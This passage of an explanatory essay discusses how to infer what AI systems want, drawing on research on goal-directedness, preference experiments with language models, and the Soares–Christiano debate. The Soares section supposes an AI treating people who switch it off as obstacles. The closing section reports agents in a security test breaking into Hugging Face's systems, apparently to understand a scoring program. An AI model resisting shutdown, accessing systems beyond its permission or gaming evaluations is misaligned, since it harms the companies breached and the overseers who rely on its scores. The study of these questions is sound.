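| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | The cheaper |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | The cheaper |
| Takes the cheaper flight whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | The cheaper |

Suppose three AI assistants always book the cheapest flight. The first wants to save money and is good at it. The second wants to waste money but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. The third wants nothing. Watching more bookings won't help us tell them apart, because if a €120 flight drops to €80 and becomes the cheapest, all three will switch to it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a procedure for turning reward functions into policies,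 that produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses the fact that we can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. The second assistant is hardly more complicated than the first, since adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The third may be simpler than either, because its planner is just the policy itself, while a realistic account of somebody's goals and biases has to contain more. The result isn't fully rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong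 and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about the agent that we can't get from observing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that learn what people want, but their argument applies equally to people trying to learn what a machine wants. It also explains why it is easier to tell what people want in ordinary life. We assume that the woman on her way to the bakery is roughly competent and wants the sort of things people want, so we don't seriously consider the possibility that she hates bread and is bad at avoiding it.

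A philosopher might say that this last assumption is part of what "want" means. On the dispositional theory, the second assistant doesn't want waste at all, because it is disposed to do what it believes will *prevent* waste. Anscombe could agree, since the assistant never tries to waste anything. This is a good reply, but it excludes only the most extreme case. Suppose another assistant wants to waste Maria's money and chooses the flight it believes is more expensive, but has the two prices mixed up. It has the disposition the theory requires, yet it books the cheaper €90 flight. We could look for other signs of its mistake, such as what it tells Maria about the prices, but then we have to assume that it is honest.

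Smaller apparent mistakes are harder to interpret in practice. If an AI assistant books a €95 flight when a €90 one was available, it may care slightly about departure times, or it may have overlooked the cheaper flight. We can't work out which from the meaning of "want".

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

Even if we can't deduce a goal from behaviour, we can ask how well a proposed goal predicts it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea, which they take from Dennett, into a formula. Their method has three steps:

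1. Choose the *decision variables*, which are the quantities that the system is supposed to control, and a *utility function*, which says how good each outcome would be for it.
2. For each average level of utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This policy does as well as the level requires and is otherwise unpredictable.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

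In symbols, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π with respect to a utility function *U* is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(*D* | what the system observes) − log 1/*n* ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies from the second step, the sum is over the decision variables *D*, *n* is the number of options for each decision, and E is the average over what the system does when it follows π. If there is only one decision, each π′ gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). β measures how rational the system is. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best option.

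MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the best predictor gives that direction a probability of 0.8. With base-2 logarithms, the predictor's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.72. A random guess scores −1, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the mouse always went to the cheese and 0 if the mouse ignored it.

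A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because β can be negative, so the score doesn't tell us whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest we could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This is sensible, but it assumes that creatures tend to get what they want, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

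The score measures only how far a system's conduct is directed at an outcome, and it is always zero for outcomes the system can't affect. This makes it unsuitable as a general measure of wanting, since Wendy the Weather Watcher would score zero for snow however much she wanted it.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a score can point to the wrong goal. In a simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was enlarged to several squares, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have succeeded by luck. But when a computer searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. Similarly, someone who always buys bread at the nearest bakery may look as if she wants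 that bakery's bread, when any bread would do.

### Yes in two wordings

In the first step of the method, we choose the decision variables, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose a chatbot answers yes to every question. It writes "Yes" half the time and "Certainly" half the time, at random, and never writes "No" or "Never".

The same record of what the chatbot wrote can give different scores, depending on what counts as the decision. If the decision is which *answer* to give, the chatbot always picks the same one of two options. A utility function that favours yes predicts this perfectly, so the chatbot scores log 1 − log ½ = 1 bit. If the decision is which of the two affirmative *wordings* to use, the chatbot chooses at random and scores 0 for every utility function.

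We might try to avoid the choice by counting the whole text as the decision, which gives four options. The best predictor gives "Yes" and "Certainly" a probability of ½ each, and the score is again log ½ − log ¼ = 1 bit. But the score stays the same only because our utility function still treats the two affirmative wordings as equally good. If we allow any utility function over texts, a chatbot that always writes "Certainly" scores 2 bits, as though it wanted to write that word. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every fully predictable policy gets the maximum score in this way, so they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

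The two scores are compatible because the chatbot is consistent in what it answers but random in how it words the answer. Someone who recorded only the wording of each affirmative reply would conclude that the chatbot had no goal. This somewhat supports the identification thesis, because "answering yes" describes an action, while "writing these letters" is closer to describing a bare movement. The support is limited because we could also have defined the first variable by listing the texts that count as yes, without calling them answers. The thesis needs the further claim that nobody could know which texts to list without thinking of them as answers.

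### Finding the decisions by experiment

Perhaps an experiment could tell us which variables are decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't blocking the pipe for a reason. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

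Their example is another mouse, this time on ice. It can set off to the left or the right, and three times out of four it goes the way it intended, but otherwise it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter can change the rules and give the mouse time to learn the new ones:

- If the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, it learns to set off to the left. Its choice depends on how its movements work.
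- If the cheese is now usually on the left, it changes direction too.
- If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting to the ice. So it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
- If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to where the cheese is. So it had been responding because of what its choice would achieve.

From these results, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as what the mouse wants. Teleological realists use a similar test to identify an agent's goal.

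We could test the chatbot in the same way. Suppose it says "Yes" because this pleases users. If we change the situation so that "Yes" annoys them, and the chatbot learns to say "No", its answer was a decision. If users begin to prefer "Certainly" and the chatbot stops writing "Yes", it could control its wording all along but had no reason to change it. We couldn't have learned this from the original record.

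By this method's definition, a thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. The thermostat alone doesn't qualify because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that stop learning after training. Maria's assistant may be an exception, even though its network no longer changes, because it can stop pressing the airline's "confirm" button if she tells it that the button now cancels bookings.

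The algorithm identifies the decisions correctly only under several assumptions. One is that every agent does whatever best serves its goals once it knows how the world has changed. This assumption, not an experiment, rules out the assistant that always defeats its own purposes. Another is that no two agents have exactly the same goal. When a person and a robot do share one, the algorithm treats all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. If Maria and her assistant both wanted only the cheapest flight, it would count them as one agent.

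### The choice that remains

The experimenter must also decide which variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects the result. If we leave out a decision, the algorithm labels its immediate effects as decisions. If we leave out what the agent wants, the algorithm labels the causes of that outcome as what the agent wants. For example, if we include the payment to Maria's airline but not her getting a seat, the algorithm will wrongly label the payment as what the assistant wants.

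Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. On the account of agency they discuss, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to serve those goals. They think we can't decide whether a system has any of these features without making a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*:

- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
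- *Source of action.* Kenton and colleagues' method answers this question only after someone has chosen the variables.
- *Goals.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. A rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some principle for telling them from real ones.
- *Adaptation.* A system that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so it seems to adapt. But since the rule never changes, we could also say that it doesn't.

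Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. An answer can depend on a choice even when some choices are much better than others. We learn a great deal about what the assistant will do by treating it as a buyer of flights, but nothing new about what the rock will do by treating it as an actor who plays a rock. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, but they leave open how to do this. They offer their argument as philosophy, not as a proof.

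The dependence on a boundary seems harmless, because it only means we must say which thing we are asking about. The dependence on variables matters more to anyone who hoped to infer wants from a complete record of behaviour. Even with a complete record of the chatbot's texts, we had to decide whether to count answers or wordings.

### What experimenters count as an act

Experiments on language models also have to settle what counts as an act. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, published by the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) counted stated choices in economic games as acts. In games where a player decides how to divide a sum of money with somebody else, most of the models favoured equal splits.

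To turn these splits into preferences, the researchers used a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people lose utility when they have more or less than others. Suppose a player divides $10 and loses *b* units of utility for each dollar she has more than the other player. While she is ahead, giving away a dollar lowers her utility by 1 unit, but it also reduces her lead by $2, which raises her utility by 2*b*. She will therefore split the money equally if *b* is more than ½, and keep it all if *b* is less. Under this theory, the models' dislike of inequality seemed stronger than what people usually show in experiments.

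These preferences were easy to change. The models kept more for themselves when the researchers disguised the game's social setting or directly altered the models' internal activity. Telling a model to play a certain sort of person had less effect. In a second task, the models accepted or rejected job offers one at a time, as a test of how much they valued later income compared with income now. Their choices in this task were harder to explain by any consistent preference.

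A language model asked to divide money has no use for it, so an equal split may show only what the model regards as the proper answer to a question about sharing. If disguising the social setting makes the model selfish, its stated choices could mean either that it wants fairness only when it sees that other people are involved or that it wants to give whatever answer suits the question.

In another experiment, researchers tried to distinguish preferring an outcome from merely saying so, using effort as the act that would show the preference. They first asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The choices were coherent. For instance, the models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. The researchers then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a good entry would bring about a certain outcome. The outcome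 came from the top third of the model's own preferences for some entries and from the bottom third for others. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged the results, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

No model wrote reliably better on any task for an outcome it had said it preferred. Even the prospect of saving a thousand people made no difference. The models could have written better, since telling them to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks. They also wrote worse when the outcome was plainly harmful, such as money for biological weapons.

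This is better evidence about wanting than stated choices are, because people who care about an outcome usually work harder for it. But it isn't conclusive, because a disposition to do what one believes will bring about an outcome shows only when one has that belief, and the models may not have believed that an essay would save anybody. The researchers reply that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did have an effect. But training may have taught the models to react to any mention of such weapons, whether or not they believe the prize is real. So the experiment gives us a reason to doubt that these stated preferences are wants, but not to conclude that the models want nothing.

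A third type of experiment treats each move as an act. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had a language model find its way to a goal through 300 small mazes, ten times each, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Because the researchers had set the goal, they knew what it was supposed to be. But when the model takes a wrong turn, we still don't know whether it lost its way or was not trying to reach the goal.

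Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave the model gpt-oss-20b a map of a maze in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 moves over 200 attempts.

The researchers used probes on the model's internal activity to estimate its "beliefs" about where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each situation, assuming that the more it valued the result of a move, the more likely it was to make that move. They could then calculate the *belief-action gap*, which is the value of the best move, given the model's beliefs, minus the value of the move it made.

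When the model had to move without reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After it had reasoned, the gap fell to 0.268. More accurate information about its position doesn't explain the drop, because in tests on new situations the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1% afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in a certain direction and then tried to move that way.

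This calculation can't establish that the model fails to do what it wants, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its moves and then used those values to judge the moves. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of moves in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing, so some of the gap may come from poor estimates of what the model values. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recover the model's true values, and that what a probe can detect may not be what the model believes.

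The researchers also treated the written reasoning as leading up to an act, not as a series of acts. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model choose a move immediately. On average, its preferred move changed six times before it settled, typically about halfway through. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, the model usually switched to that move, and did so 62.5% of the time even when it had been at least 95% sure. If a sentence can redirect the model so easily, it is hard to say whether the model had wanted its first choice or had not yet decided.

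### Long tasks and wanting

Short mazes may be a poor test of whether an AI system wants anything. In 2023, when AI systems still did badly at most long projects, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same. Anything that completes a long task in a complicated world will meet obstacles nobody planned for, and must return to pursuing its target after each one. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviourist sense", and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it threw out the oranges somebody had put in it, fetched apples from the larder and plugged itself back in.

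Soares added that the target need not be the one the system was trained for. Evolution shaped people to have many descendants, but they came to want things like good food and their friends' admiration, and they invented contraception. An AI system that keeps returning to a target it wasn't trained for might treat people who try to switch it off as one more obstacle.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that "want" has two senses in this argument. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would do most to bring about X?" If we carry out its answers and ask again whenever something goes wrong, we may complete a long task. But the system would have helped us just as well with Y if we had asked about Y. If this counts as wanting X, then we can change what the system wants by changing the question. Soares is worried about wants that people can't control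 or test, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has any. Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, and he thinks they would most likely want reward, or whatever went along with reward in training.

Christiano is right that the second kind of want doesn't follow from the first. But a want can be real even if somebody else controls it, as when a human travel agent wants to book whatever flight her client asks for. In Soares's sense, Maria's assistant wants her to have a seat to Lisbon if it keeps looking when flights sell out. To answer Christiano's question, we have to find out what stays the same when the request changes. If an assistant cuts corners to earn a high rating wherever Maria is going, the high rating is a more lasting goal for it than getting her to any particular destination.

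The exchange between Soares and Christiano also depends on what we count as the system. A network that only recommends the next step may have no target beyond giving a good recommendation, while the software that keeps asking it for steps and carries them out keeps pursuing the same target. Soares can therefore say that the whole system wants the result, even if, as Christiano can say, the network, its most capable part, does not.

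By 2026, investigators had to judge the motives of real agents that had worked for days. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

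METR's judgement that the agents wanted to understand the scoring could not rest on the break-in alone, because an agent that wanted the answers might have broken in too. Their behaviour afterwards could help distinguish the two motives, since an agent that wanted the answers could stop once it had them, whereas one that wanted to understand the scoring would go on to study the program. The agents' written reasoning is further evidence, if it reflects what moved them. But even if METR is right, the agents may have wanted to understand the scoring only as a means to a high score. To find out, we would need to know what they would have done if understanding the program had not helped them score well.
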